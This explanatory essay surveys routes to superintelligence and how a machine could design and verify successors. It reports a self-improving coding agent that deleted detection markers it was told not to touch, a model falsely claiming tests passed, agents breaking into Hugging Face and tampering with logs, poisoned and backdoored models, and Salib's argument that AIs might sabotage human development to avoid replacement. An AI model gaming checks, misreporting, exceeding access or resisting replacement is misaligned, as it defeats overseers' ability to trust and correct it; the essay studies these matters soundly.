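To emulate a brain, researchers would scan it in enough detail to build a computer model that works the same way internally. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, distinguish this from a simulation, which only has to produce the same outputs. Their example is a language model trained on someone's diary. It might imitate the writer's style convincingly, but if asked about a childhood memory the diary doesn't mention, it would probably make one up. A true emulation would contain the memory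 or report that it had none.

The people building a brain emulation specify how much biological detail to include and which equations govern the simulated neurons. The scanned brain supplies the rest of the design, so they need an enormous amount of data but no theory of intelligence.

So far, researchers have complete wiring maps only for very small animals. The newest, published in *Cell* on 3 September 2026, covers the brain and nerve cord of a male fruit fly. Google and the Janelia Research Campus, a US biology institute, sliced the tissue, photographed the slices with electron microscopes and used AI to trace the neurons. Human experts then corrected the errors. ilSoftware.it's *La mappa del cervello di una mosca ora fa girare DOOM* reports over 166,000 neurons and about 125 million connections. The New Indian Express' *Scientists map 300 million connections in fruit fly brain* reports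 over 300 million connections, possibly because the two outlets count different things.

The human brain has about 86 billion neurons. The largest piece mapped at this level of detail is about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the whole, and Zanichelli and colleagues note that researchers had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. The cost per neuron has fallen from an estimated $16,500 for the first worm map to about $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish, but at $100 each, a human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion to map. The uncompressed images would take up at least two zettabytes, enough to fill two billion one-terabyte drives.

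A wiring map leaves out much of what determines how a brain behaves. Electron microscopy shows which neurons connect, but it reveals little about the molecules that set the strength of a connection or how easily a neuron fires. To fill the gap, researchers would like to record the brain in action, but no one has recorded every signal from at least 90% of the neurons in any animal at once. Zanichelli and colleagues think this will stay extremely difficult in mammals for the foreseeable future. They also consider it an open question which biological details an emulation needs.

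Some claims go beyond this evidence. In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems announced that it had connected an emulation of a fly's brain, with over 125,000 neurons, to a simulated body. It planned to emulate a mouse brain of 70 million neurons within two years. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, Eon's brain model came from a paper published in 2024, and the company had not released the new part, which linked the model to the body. After the September map appeared, hobbyists connected it to video games. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, the neuroscientist Mineault (2026) examined the demonstrations and concluded that "we have not uploaded flies". Most of the demonstrations whose code he could find did not run a full loop from sensation to movement.

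Suppose researchers overcame these obstacles and emulated a talented mathematician. With enough hardware, they could run her at fifty times normal speed, so that she did fifty years of work in one, and they could make a thousand copies. Together they would add a huge amount to mathematics. But the copies would all have the same brain, so any problem she could never solve, however long she worked, would be beyond them too, and researchers would have to change that brain to make them more intelligent.

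An emulated brain would be easier to change than a living one. Researchers could save a copy, alter some connections, test the result and go back to the copy if it was worse, assuming they were willing to experiment on what might be a person. But a scan wouldn't show which alterations would help. Without a theory of how the brain produces intelligence, researchers would have to rely on trial and error, which is evolutionary search from a very good starting point.

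### Biological enhancement

Embryo selection is the most developed proposal for raising human intelligence biologically. Doctors fertilise several eggs outside the body, a laboratory reads each embryo's DNA, and the parents choose the embryo with the highest predicted intelligence. The prediction is a polygenic score, which adds up the tiny statistical effects of thousands of genetic variants. People only have to rank the embryos, so, as with training an AI, they don't need to know how a better brain works.

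In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, Shulman and Bostrom (2014) estimated the gains by assuming that the genetic potential of siblings varies with a standard deviation of 7.5 IQ points. According to *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), they found that choosing the best of 10 embryos gives an average gain of 11.5 points over choosing at random. The highest of ten random draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and 1.54 × 7.5 is about 11.5. The multiplier rises to 2.51 for the best of 100, a gain of 18.8 points, and to 3.24 for the best of 1,000, a gain of 24.3 points.

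The first tenfold increase in embryos therefore adds 7.3 points, and the next adds only 5.5. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* explains why. After ten embryos, the next one has roughly a one in ten chance of being the best so far, but after a hundred the chance is only about one in a hundred, and any improvement is likely to be smaller.

These figures all assume perfect prediction of genetic potential. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* estimates that choosing the best of 10 embryos could gain at most about 9 points using common genetic variants, and about 3 using the best score available in 2016. The expected gain falls below one point when it also accounts for embryos that don't survive freezing or implantation. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* gives a lower ceiling of about 6 points, based on how much genes explain differences within a family.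 Companies already sell embryo selection. However, *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* notes that a score that works across a population may partly reflect differences in family background, which don't help in choosing between siblings.

Even the most generous estimates imply slow progress by the standards of AI. A human generation takes 20 to 30 years, so a gain of 11.5 IQ points per generation is about half a point a year. An embryo chosen in 2026 would begin a research career around 2050. By then, an AI developer whose design cycle took three months could have completed about a hundred cycles. Shulman and Bostrom expected selection alone to have effects over 50 years that were "significant (but likely not drastic)".

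They also described iterated embryo selection, which would avoid waiting for each generation to grow up. A laboratory would select the best embryos, turn their stem cells into sperm and eggs within about six months, combine these into new embryos, and select again. Ten rounds might take five years. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* estimates that the necessary biology will take more than ten years to develop and gives a rough guess of $1 million to $100 million for the cost of a project. Iterated selection could not add any genetic variant that the original donors lacked. Gene editing or synthetic DNA could remove that limit, but nobody can yet make thousands of safe edits or build a whole human genome reliably.

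With repeated selection, no one would see an adult until the end. Each round would rely on the same polygenic score, and small errors in it could accumulate over ten rounds. Scientists derived those scores from people within the normal range, so they would be guessing about genomes unlike any that have existed. To check their guesses, they would have to wait for a child to grow up, and a generation would again take decades.

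### The routes compared

Developers now routinely extend only two of the five methods, training and evolutionary search, and they increasingly combine them. The generation times below are approximate.

| Route | Generation time | Cost of a further step | Extendibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written programs | Hours for a rule, years for a system | More expert labour, as rules increasingly conflict | Poor in human hands |
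| Training large networks | Several months or more | A multiple of the previous compute, plus new data and tasks | Good so far, with no known end point |
| Evolutionary search | Seconds to months, depending on the test | Many more candidates to build and score | Good where a cheap, reliable test exists |
| Brain emulation | Unknown for the first human brain, short for later copies | Hardware for more speed or copies | Good for speed and numbers, poor for ability unless researchers learn what to change |
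| Embryo selection | 20 to 30 years | More embryos for smaller gains, or another generation | Limited by the donors' genes and the accuracy of the score |

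## What could make direct design workable for a very capable machine

The people who wrote expert systems by hand couldn't state much of what specialists know, and their rules interfered with one another. A far more capable designer might overcome both problems. But "programming a greater intelligence" can mean three different jobs, and a machine could be very good at one and no better than people at another.

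Taken literally, designing a mind means deciding what every part will compute and then building the parts, as a programmer does with a spreadsheet program. Only this is direct design from start to finish. Designing a mind can also mean editing a trained network, which applies direct design to part of the system. The designer works out how the network produces some behaviour and changes its weights (the adjustable numbers that training sets) to get a different behaviour. A third meaning is writing a better training procedure, which leaves the contents of the mind to the training, so the designer needn't know how the result will work.

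Human developers put most of their effort into training. They also edit trained networks, though often by rule of thumb. For example, to make a model more polite, a researcher can record its internal activity on polite and rude prompts, average each set, subtract the rude average from the polite one, and add the result to the model's activity as it runs. In *Transmuting prompts into weights*, Mazzawi and Wunder (2025) describe such techniques as powerful but often lacking a theory, and try to supply one. Researchers have written whole networks by hand only when the networks were very small.

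A superintelligence might do all three jobs better by predicting what a change will do before making it. Yudkowsky gives the example of the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942 by stacking layers of uranium and graphite bricks. Fermi calculated that the reaction would become self-sustaining between the 56th and 57th layers. His team therefore had control rods in place, pulled the last one out a little at a time, watched the reaction double every two minutes, and shut it down after 28 minutes. Someone who just kept adding bricks could have passed the threshold without warning. AI developers are closer to that person, because they can forecast how well a larger model will predict text but have no theory of thinking as good as Fermi's theory of neutrons.

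### What each advantage would help with

*From AGI to ASI* lists six advantages of digital minds that grow as computers improve: faster input and output, faster internal processing, larger working memory, independence from any particular machine, exact copying, and direct sharing of experience. All six depend on an AI being code and data that a computer can read.

A machine's access to its own internals would help it most with editing. Neuroscientists struggle to record even a small animal's brain, but a program can read every weight in a network and log every intermediate value while it runs. An AI could also change its own design faster than human genes change. But access doesn't by itself bring understanding, since AI companies have complete access to their own models today and still can't explain most of what the models do.

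A large working memory would help a machine trace how a change in one part of a system affects the rest. Some models now have around a trillion weights, and a person reading one every second would need about 31,700 years to read them all. Human engineers divide a large system among teams, and mistakes often arise where one team's part meets another's. A machine that could hold the whole system in working memory might avoid some of those mistakes.

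But a large memory could also make understanding less likely. Genewein and colleagues cite an argument by the computer scientist Neil Lawrence that people form simple, general ideas partly because they can take in and pass on so little information. A machine without that limit may not need such ideas and may never form them. Direct design needs them, because a designer who has memorised a trillion numbers but has no simpler account of them can't predict what a new arrangement would do.

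A designer that reasoned at fifty times human speed could finish a researcher's six-month analysis in under four days. Faster reading would also let it take in all the relevant research and the full records of earlier experiments.

Copying itself would help a machine with work that divides into many similar pieces. Researchers already have tools that break a language model's activity into millions of "features", patterns that often correspond to a recognisable idea. If checking a feature took an hour, one person would need about 500 years of full-time work to check a million. Ten thousand copies of a machine working at the same speed would need 100 hours. Each copy would start with everything the original had learned, and the copies could share their results directly. The copies would still have to combine a million small explanations into an account of the whole model, and they might all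 overlook the same things.

Copies would also make good experimental subjects. To test whether some part of a network stores a fact, the designer could remove that part from a copy, see whether the fact disappeared, and throw the copy away. Such experiments take little compute when the effect shows up as soon as the copy runs. A new learning rule takes more compute to test, because the designer has to train a network with it first.

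Being able to move to different hardware would help a designer more in building a mind than in understanding one, because the designer could then plan the hardware and software together.

### Trained networks turned into programs

The clearest evidence that people can understand a trained network comes from small networks that learned to add hours on a clock, where 10 o'clock plus 5 hours is 3 o'clock. Nanda, Chan and colleagues fully reverse-engineered such networks in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023). The networks were transformers, the design behind most language models. According to *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), they had one layer and used a clock of 113 hours, which allows only 12,769 different sums.

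The network turns each number into an angle, like a hand on a dial, and adds the two angles using a standard identity from trigonometry. For each possible answer, it then turns the hand back by that answer's angle. The answer that brings the hand closest to zero gets the highest score. The network does this on several dials at once, each turning at a different rate. Nobody programmed the method, and few people would have thought of using it to add whole numbers.

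Nanda and colleagues knew the mechanism, so they could watch it develop. Networks like these first memorise their training examples and do badly on new ones, then much later suddenly improve on the new ones. The researchers found that the dial mechanism had grown gradually before this jump, which came as the network removed what it had memorised. A designer who watched only the test score might have stopped the run too early.

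An explanation of one network may not fit another that has learned the same task. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) cites work showing that some networks do modular addition by a method called "pizza" rather than the one called "clock", and that a network can use several methods in parallel.

In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) automated the whole process for recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time and update an internal memory. Their program, MIPS, trains the smallest network that can do a task perfectly, simplifies its weights, and looks for distinct states in its memory. It then searches for short formulas that describe how the states change, and writes them out as Python code. In a network that added binary numbers, the memory states fell into four tight clusters, one for each combination of the digit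 to write down and the digit to carry. The resulting program was the binary version of the carrying method taught in school.

Simplification made the programs much more readable. For a network that added the last five numbers in a list, the unsimplified program worked but was full of constants such as 190, 472 and 480, while the simplified one stored five numbers and added them.

MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's newest model, solved 30 when given examples of the inputs and outputs. MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 Turbo did not, so together they solved 43. But Michaud and colleagues kept only tasks that a network had learned perfectly, and no network needed a memory of more than 81 numbers. MIPS also failed when the memory didn't fall into clean clusters, for example when a network tracked a majority with a continuously varying quantity. This is a serious limit because much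 of what people want from AI involves matters of degree.

*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) extracted simple programs from transformers that had each learned one artificial task, and *Weights to Code* (2026) did so from a specially built transformer. Researchers don't yet know whether language models, which learn a huge variety of tasks together, contain separate small programs of this kind.

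For language models, researchers have mostly explained individual parts. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) argues that human-led explanation becomes increasingly infeasible as models grow. It found that AI agents could produce useful explanations, though no single model was best throughout. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026), agents proposed rival explanations of a feature and tested them with specially written prompts. This worked better than having a model label the feature in one attempt. Nobody could use these explanations to rebuild the model.

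### Networks that a language model wrote

In November 2026, researchers at MIT reported that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's latest large model, could write a working network's weights in a single reply. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*. They asked Astra for the 20,486 weights of a network that plays a simplified version of the arcade game Breakout, without tools or a chance to test its answer. Two of its three networks scored 514 and 550, close to the 517 that the MIT group had reported, and the third scored 307. Astra did equally well on mirrored and upside-down versions of the game that Goworek and colleagues had invented, so it wasn't recalling a network it had seen.

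Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, a model from Anthropic, then separately translated one of the networks back into Python by studying its weights without running it. Both Python versions chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 positions the researchers tested.

This is literally direct design, but of something very simple. The network calculates where the ball will land and moves the paddle there. It ignores the bricks, and only 815 of its weights are not zero. Astra had in effect thought of a short program and written it as network weights, and its ordinary Python programs play better. Astra did worst at recognising handwritten digits, which people do easily but nobody knows how to do with a short program. Its networks were right only 50% of the time, while comparing each image with the average picture of each digit gets 82% right, and a trained network of the same size gets 97%.

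Translating the network back into Python was easier than it sounds, because the network had begun as a program. By contrast, training usually sets nearly every weight and spreads the computation across them. The table shows how Astra did when Goworek and colleagues gave it the raw weights of trained networks and no way to run code. The "poisoned" models produce gibberish when they receive a secret keyword. An adapter is a small add-on that changes a model's behaviour.

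| What Astra had to read | What it worked out | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Networks for three new games, about 17,000 weights each | Where things are on the board | Most of the rules, such as which action hits a mole |
| Two language models of 190 million weights, one poisoned throughout training | Which one was poisoned, in 10 of 10 runs | The keyword and what it does |
| The same, with the poison added at the end | Which one was poisoned, in 7 of 10 runs, too few to rule out luck | The keyword and what it does |
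| Two adapters, one trained to lie or run a scam | Which one was malicious, in 23 of 32 runs | What the malicious adapter does |
| Two adapters, one with a hidden trigger | Nothing better than chance | The trigger and what it does |

Astra could often tell that a network was unusual without finding out what it did, which an editor needs to know. Goworek and colleagues also doubt that editing weights would drive self-improvement, because running a frontier model to write weights may cost more than training them.

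These abilities are improving quickly, however. In late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 mostly guessed when asked to name a network's game from its weights, giving the same answer for 19 of 20 networks. By July 2026, Claude Opus 5 named the game correctly 28 times out of 29, although it still couldn't write a strong network. A superintelligence may not have Astra's limits.

### An ideal that no computer can run

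A superintelligence might instead try to derive a mind from first principles. Theorists have already defined an ideal for it to aim at. AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter devised, is an imaginary agent that chooses its actions as follows:

1. It lists every program that could be producing what it observes, including the rewards it receives.
2. It gives shorter programs a higher starting probability, which halves with each extra bit of length. A 20-bit program therefore starts with about a thousandth of the probability of a 10-bit one.
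3. After each observation, it lowers the probability of programs that predicted something else and raises that of the rest.
4. It works out the average future reward of each possible plan across all these programs, then takes the first step of the best plan.

No other agent has a higher expected reward than AIXI when averaged over all the worlds that a program could produce, with simpler worlds counting for more. AIXI also explores sensibly without a special rule, because finding out which program produces its world helps it get more reward later.

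No computer can run AIXI. The list of programs is infinite, and some of them run forever without producing another symbol. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can identify those programs, so a computer trying to run AIXI could wait forever for one of them to produce its next symbol.

Designing a very intelligent machine may still be possible. Programmers can write approximations to AIXI that improve with more computation, and there may be a lot of room between human intelligence and the ideal. But the simplest approximations need enormous increases in computation for small gains. *From AGI to ASI* compares AIXI to thermodynamics, which explains the limits of engines but not how to build a modern one.

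AIXI is also a poor guide for a machine that redesigns itself. It can model only worlds that a computer could simulate, and no computer could simulate AIXI, so it can't model a world that contains itself. Newer versions of the theory address this problem. Genewein and colleagues point out that training a large network to predict text can count as a rough, practical approximation of AIXI's method of prediction. The theory therefore gives some support to the method developers already use.

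### Why powerful predictors must be complex

Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, looked for something more practical than AIXI. He wanted a simple and powerful method of prediction that a computer could run, but he proved in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2006) that no such method exists.

In his proof, a predictor is a program that reads a string of 0s and 1s and guesses the next digit. It has learned a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. The complexity of a sequence is the length of the shortest program that generates it, and the complexity of a predictor is the length of the shortest program that makes the same predictions.

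For any predictor, we can build a sequence that it always gets wrong. We write down the opposite of its first guess, show it that digit, write down the opposite of its next guess, and continue forever. The sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor, because a program that generates it needs only a copy of the predictor and a short instruction to reverse each guess. A 5,000-bit predictor must therefore fail on some sequence with a complexity of about 5,000 bits. Likewise, a predictor that can learn every sequence with a complexity of up to a million bits must itself have a complexity of roughly a million bits or more.

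Legg then showed that, beyond some level, nobody can prove that a particular predictor is this powerful. Suppose someone could prove it for a predictor that learns every sequence of up to a million bits. A program could check all possible proofs in order, stop at the first one that succeeds, and print the predictor it describes. The program would be short, because it would need only the rules of proof and the number one million, which takes 20 bits to write. It would therefore be a short description of a predictor that has no short description, which is a contradiction. Legg estimates that this limit begins at a complexity of around 1,000 bits. He concludes that people will have to develop very general predictors mainly by experiment.

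The theorem is an obstacle to finding a short formula for intelligence, but it allows more complex designs. The required complexity is not large by the standards of software, since a million bits is only 125 kilobytes, less than many photographs. A designer also doesn't have to write that complexity by hand, because a short training program can produce a very complex network by learning regularities from a large amount of data.

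The same reasoning does limit a machine that works in isolation. Anything a program prints without outside input is at most slightly more complex than the program itself. So without new data, a machine couldn't design a successor able to learn every sequence up to a complexity far above the machine's own, even when the machine's complexity includes everything it has already learned.

Legg's hard cases are also very unusual. He showed that one small predictor can learn any sequence whose *n*th digit takes fewer than 2ⁿ steps to compute, and that class probably includes nearly everything people want to predict. But by the hundredth digit, his predictor would need up to about 6 × 10⁶⁰ steps, so nobody could use it. The theorem leaves open the practical question of whether a simple predictor could learn ordinary sequences quickly, which Legg thought would be much harder to analyse.

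The limit on proof applies to one broad guarantee, that a predictor can learn every sequence up to some complexity. Narrower guarantees are possible. For example, Michaud and colleagues proved that the addition program they extracted gives the right answer for any two binary numbers.

### Whether understanding can keep up

A more capable mind may be harder to understand. If the difficulty rises at least as fast as the mind's ability to understand things, a machine will never know enough about itself to design its successor directly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) warns that the gap between what AI models can do and what people understand about them may widen as models grow. The evidence so far fits this pattern, since researchers have completely explained tiny networks but only partly explained large models.

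But that evidence comes mostly from a period when the networks grew and the people studying them became no more intelligent, so the gap would have widened even if a more intelligent investigator could have kept up. When AI models became the investigators, they improved at interpreting small networks within a year, but those networks stayed the same size. Nobody has yet tested what happens when the investigator and the network become more capable together.

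Direct design may not require complete self-understanding. A superintelligence could study a smaller, older system, find out what makes it work, and use those principles in a new one. It could also make its successor easier to understand than itself. Researchers have trained networks in which only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero, which makes them easier to understand but less capable.

A machine might also understand minds well and still prefer to train its successor. It could use that understanding to choose better learning rules, notice a useful mechanism forming before test scores improved, or identify examples from which the successor was learning the wrong thing. Better data alone can sometimes make a system more capable. DeepMind's AlphaZero reached superhuman play in chess and Go by learning from games against itself, with no change to its design. A superintelligence could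 similarly solve millions of hard problems and train its successor on the solutions.

This approach seems the more likely way for a very capable machine to begin, because training already works on tasks that nobody can program directly. But it gives up one of the main advantages of direct design, that the successor could be ready as soon as the designer finished writing it. If training still took three months, a machine that could plan its successor in an afternoon would complete only about four design cycles a year.

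## Checking that a successor is better and keeps its designer's goals

Before putting a successor to work, its designer needs to know whether it is more capable and whether it will pursue the same goals. An engineer can check a bridge by calculating the load on each part, but nobody can do the equivalent for a mind much smarter than their own. Anyone who could predict every move of a brilliant chess player, for example, could play just as well by making those moves.

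But a weaker player can still predict that the brilliant one will win. That prediction is based on general facts, such as what the brilliant player is trying to do and how well it searches for moves. Researchers call this kind of reasoning Vingean reflection, after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who wrote about how hard it is to foresee what smarter minds would do.

### Proof before every change

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes a machine that makes no change to itself without a proof. It starts with an ordinary problem-solving program and a second program that searches for proofs. It also has a set of axioms, statements it may take for granted, about its hardware, its own code, its surroundings and its rewards. It then works as follows:

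1. The searcher writes a candidate program that would change the machine's code.
2. It tries to prove that running the candidate now would bring more expected reward than leaving the code alone.
3. If it succeeds, the machine runs the candidate, which may replace any part of the code, including the searcher. If not, it tries another.

"Leaving the code alone" includes continuing to look for better changes, so the machine doesn't accept a small gain that would spoil its chance of a larger one. The same rule protects its goals, since it can adopt new goals only after proving that they are better by the standard of its current ones.

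Schmidhuber did not rely on tests because the machine would have to run a program for a whole lifetime to measure its lifetime reward, and so could test only one.

Some proofs would be easy, such as a proof that doubling the speed of a subroutine is worth the moment it takes to make the change. But the machine has to ignore any change it can't prove is an improvement, and the search for proofs can be hopelessly slow. The searcher tests programs that write proofs, and it gives longer programs a much smaller share of its time. If the programming language has ten instructions, a program of 20 instructions gets about one part in 10²⁰ of the search time. Even if that program needed only a microsecond to write its proof, the search could take about three million years. The machine could rewrite its searcher to be faster, but it would first have to find a proof that the rewrite helps.

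Finding suitable axioms is a further difficulty. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding a testing tool to an AI system that writes code. The tool sounds useful, but it might confuse the system if it was designed for a different set-up. Whether it does depends on how the system's language model was trained, and nobody has axioms from which to derive the answer.

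### The Löbian obstacle

Even with unlimited time for proofs, a designer that wants its successor to reason as it does would face a problem that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described in 2013. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* describes an agent that creates such a successor as "tiling itself", because the same pattern repeats from one agent to the next, like tiles on a floor.

Suppose a designer acts only when it can prove from a set of axioms, T, that the action is safe. It wants to build a successor with the same axioms and the same rule. It can't foresee what the successor will do, so it has to argue in general terms:

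1. The successor will act only if it has proved from T that the action is safe.
2. Whatever T proves is true.
3. Therefore, whatever the successor does will be safe.

The designer can't prove the second line, even though it looks harmless because the designer already relies on T for everything. According to a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, T can prove "if T proves this statement, then it is true" only for statements that T already proves. If T could prove this for every statement, it would therefore prove every statement, including that 0 equals 1. So the designer can act on a proof it has found but can't prove that it should trust one it hasn't seen.

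A designer can approve a successor whose axioms are weaker than its own. Suppose the first level consists of the axioms of arithmetic, and each higher level adds the assumption that whatever can be proved at the level below is true. A designer at level 100 can approve a successor at level 99, which can approve one at level 98, and so on. The series ends after 99 successors, and each can prove less than its maker.

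A Gödel machine faces the same difficulty whenever a rewrite would let it make further changes based on proofs it hasn't yet found. Schmidhuber points out that a proof in favour of a rewrite would also cover the later rewrites that depend on it, but the obstacle is one reason to doubt that the machine could find such a proof.

None of this prevents self-improvement in general, since human engineers often build new systems without proving that they are safe. The difficulty is for designers that insist on certainty. According to *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025), Stuart Armstrong noticed in 2013 that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities, but he didn't show that such agents would preserve their properties in their successors. The paper sketches proofs that they would, under certain conditions, if they choose the option with the highest expected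 value.

The conditions are demanding. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an unreviewed draft, tries to relax the assumption that an agent already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. It allows the agent to be wrong about its own future choices. The error carries through to the result without growing, so an agent whose forecasts are off by at most two units of value would never see more than two units of advantage in changing itself. But the obstacle disappears only if the error shrinks towards zero as the agent learns, and the draft doesn't guarantee that it will.

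That is a serious gap here, because a designer can't know everything a smarter successor will conclude. *Seeking Collaborators*, an appeal for help with this research, treats tiling as part of the broader question of when one intelligence can trust another. Demski is still working on it. MATS's *Abram Demski* describes a project in which one learning system represents human progress in science and philosophy and another represents progress in AI. The aim is to find out when one should trust the other.

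### Testing instead of proving

Zhang and colleagues built the Darwin Gödel Machine, which replaces proof with tests. It improves coding agents, each made up of a language model and the code that gives the model its tools and working methods. The first agent had only two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files.

In each round, the system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. The parent studies its test records, proposes a new feature, and adds it to a copy of its code. The new agent attempts ten programming tasks, and more if it does well. The system keeps any new agent that can still edit code, even if its score is low.

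After 80 rounds, the best agents had better editing tools and made several attempts at a task before choosing one. The table compares them with the starting agent. SWE-bench and Polyglot are collections of programming tasks.

| Test | Starting agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, during the search | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot, 50 tasks during the search | 14.0% | 38.0% |
| Polyglot, all tasks | 14.2% | 30.7% |
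| SWE-bench, with the newer model Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Polyglot, with the best agent from the SWE-bench search | 14.2% | 28.9% |

A small test can overstate an improvement. On the 50 Polyglot tasks that guided the search, the gain was 24 percentage points, but on the full set it was only 16.5. The highest scorer among many candidates tends to be lucky as well as good. The gains were still real, since they carried over to another language model and another set of tasks.

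Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which the original agent designed every new one. The new agents improved at first, but the gains soon tapered off. This is a small piece of direct evidence that a better designer produces better successors. However, the underlying language model and the procedure for choosing parents never changed.

In another experiment, the system cheated on a test of whether it had fixed one of its own faults. When its records grew long, its language model sometimes claimed that it had run tests and that they had all passed, when it had run none. Zhang and colleagues set the system to fix this. Their code inserted markers whenever the model really used a tool, and a detector looked for those markers in the model's ordinary text, where they would show that it was imitating a tool. One agent actually reduced the problem and scored 1.67 out of 2. Another scored a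 perfect 2 after only two modifications, by removing the markers, which its instructions had told it not to change. The detector then found nothing, although the model could still invent results.

A designer that relied only on the score would have chosen the cheat. The researchers had hidden the detector's code from the agents, which cheated more often when the code was visible.

More capable systems have interfered with checks on a larger scale. Chan and colleagues cite a case in which roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents were supposed to complete computer-security tests separately. They coordinated over a makeshift message board, broke into the AI company Hugging Face, and tried to tamper with the records of their actions. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, concluded in August 2026 that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to learn how the test scored them.

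Even a score earned without cheating may measure the wrong thing. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, a follow-up to the Darwin Gödel Machine, Wang, Piękos and colleagues found that an agent's score on programming tasks doesn't match its potential for further self-improvement. They therefore guide the search with a measure based on an agent's whole line of descent, as *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) explains. An agent that scores 35% but has descendants that reach 55% can be a better choice than one that scores 40% but has descendants that get no higher than 42%.

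Chalmers's argument requires each machine to be better than the last at designing machines, not just at other tasks. Design ability takes longer to check than performance on those tasks, because the only direct test is to have the machine design a successor, and preferably to continue for several generations.

According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), systems such as Hyperagents can rewrite the procedure they use to modify themselves. That could remove a limit that people built in. But a system that could also edit its own test might raise its score without improving, so someone has to prevent it from changing the test.

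### Whether a system would build a successor at all

A designer that can't check its successor's goals might decide not to build it. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that many capable AI systems would make this choice. People usually worry about building smarter AI because it is hard to give a system the goals they intend, and a capable system with different goals may compete with them for resources. Salib argues that an AI that builds a smarter AI faces the same danger. When he writes that AI systems have fears, he means only that they would act as if they had them.

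An AI may not gain an advantage over people here by training its successor with the same scoring formula that trained it, because a system doesn't necessarily adopt the formula as its goal. Salib describes an experiment in which an AI earned rewards for opening chests, each of which needed a key. During training, chests always outnumbered keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When researchers then gave the AI twice as many keys as chests, it kept collecting keys it had no use for.

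An AI that people trained to make paper clips might learn to value bending metal. If it trained a successor the same way, the successor might discover that casting clips is faster and value that instead. To prevent this, the AI would need to copy its own learned goals, which are spread across billions of weights. GPT-6 Astra failed to work out from a network's weights what a hidden trigger did, which suggests how difficult copying those goals could be.

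Salib expects AI systems to acquire three abilities in order of difficulty: recognising this danger, improving themselves, and giving a successor the right goals. A system with the first two but not the third would have a reason to wait. He therefore predicts that progress will level off for a time at about the human level, at least if the AI systems can influence it. If securing a successor's goals were easier than improving its abilities, progress would not pause in this way, but people could probably solve the problem too.

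Salib's prediction is about systems that act on their own goals. Present systems help build their successors because companies direct them to, so their behavior doesn't test the prediction.

Critics reply that a system could expand its abilities without creating a rival, by making exact copies of itself. Salib answers that the system's goals may refer to itself, so that if each copy wants to maximise the metal it bends, the copies will compete for metal. He thinks such goals are likely because training usually rewards a system for what it does itself. A designer could reduce the risk by making copies that delete themselves after a task. Salib's objection also has little force if the original cares about the total number of paper clips, whichever copy makes them.

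Some other improvements also leave a system's learned goals mostly unchanged. The Darwin Gödel Machine changed an agent's tools and working methods but not the weights of its language model. Faster hardware is similar, though Salib notes that building it may require visible work in the physical world, and that a mind running much faster might come to behave differently. Such improvements could make a system much more capable before it had to risk retraining.

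Competition could also force a system to build a successor. If 99 systems out of 100 refused, the remaining one could still build it. Salib thinks AI systems might cooperate better than people do, because they could show one another their code and there might be only a few of them at first. But human developers would still be building new models. He suggests that the AI systems might sabotage that work, partly because companies are likely to stop running old models when better ones arrive. A system that expects people to replace it anyway might instead choose to build a successor that probably shares its goals, rather than let people design one.

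Salib accepts that a better understanding of trained networks would remove the reason to wait before building a successor. A machine that could read its own goals and its successor's could compare them before handing over any work. The reluctance he describes is therefore more likely to delay a series of successors than to end it, and the delay would be longest for machines that could train successors without understanding them.

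If an AI designer has goals that people didn't intend, a successor that passes the designer's check would keep those goals, which people would consider a failure. Chan and colleagues warn that a misaligned system, meaning one with such goals, could "poison" the development of its successors. People would then need their own way to check the successor.

### How much time to spend on checking

AI research has an advantage over many other fields because a program can often test a change to another program quickly. Chan and colleagues contrast this with biology, where results can be slow, costly and unreliable. A run of the Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench took about two weeks, or roughly four hours for each new agent. It saved time by giving all 200 tasks only to agents that had done well on 60.

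Smaller improvements take much larger tests to detect. If two agents attempt separate sets of tasks and succeed about half the time, it takes about 200 tasks each to detect a difference of ten percentage points with reasonable confidence. Detecting a difference of one point takes about 20,000 each. Ruling out rare failures also takes large tests. To be 95% confident that a system misbehaves less than once in 10,000 tasks, a tester needs to see about 30,000 tasks without a failure.

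With enough computers, a designer can run all these tests at once, so they need not take long. Other checks can't be split up. If a fault appears only after a system has worked on a project for a month, the designer has to let it work that long to find the fault. A designer can skip such checks and start the next cycle sooner, but an undetected fault may then pass to every later generation.

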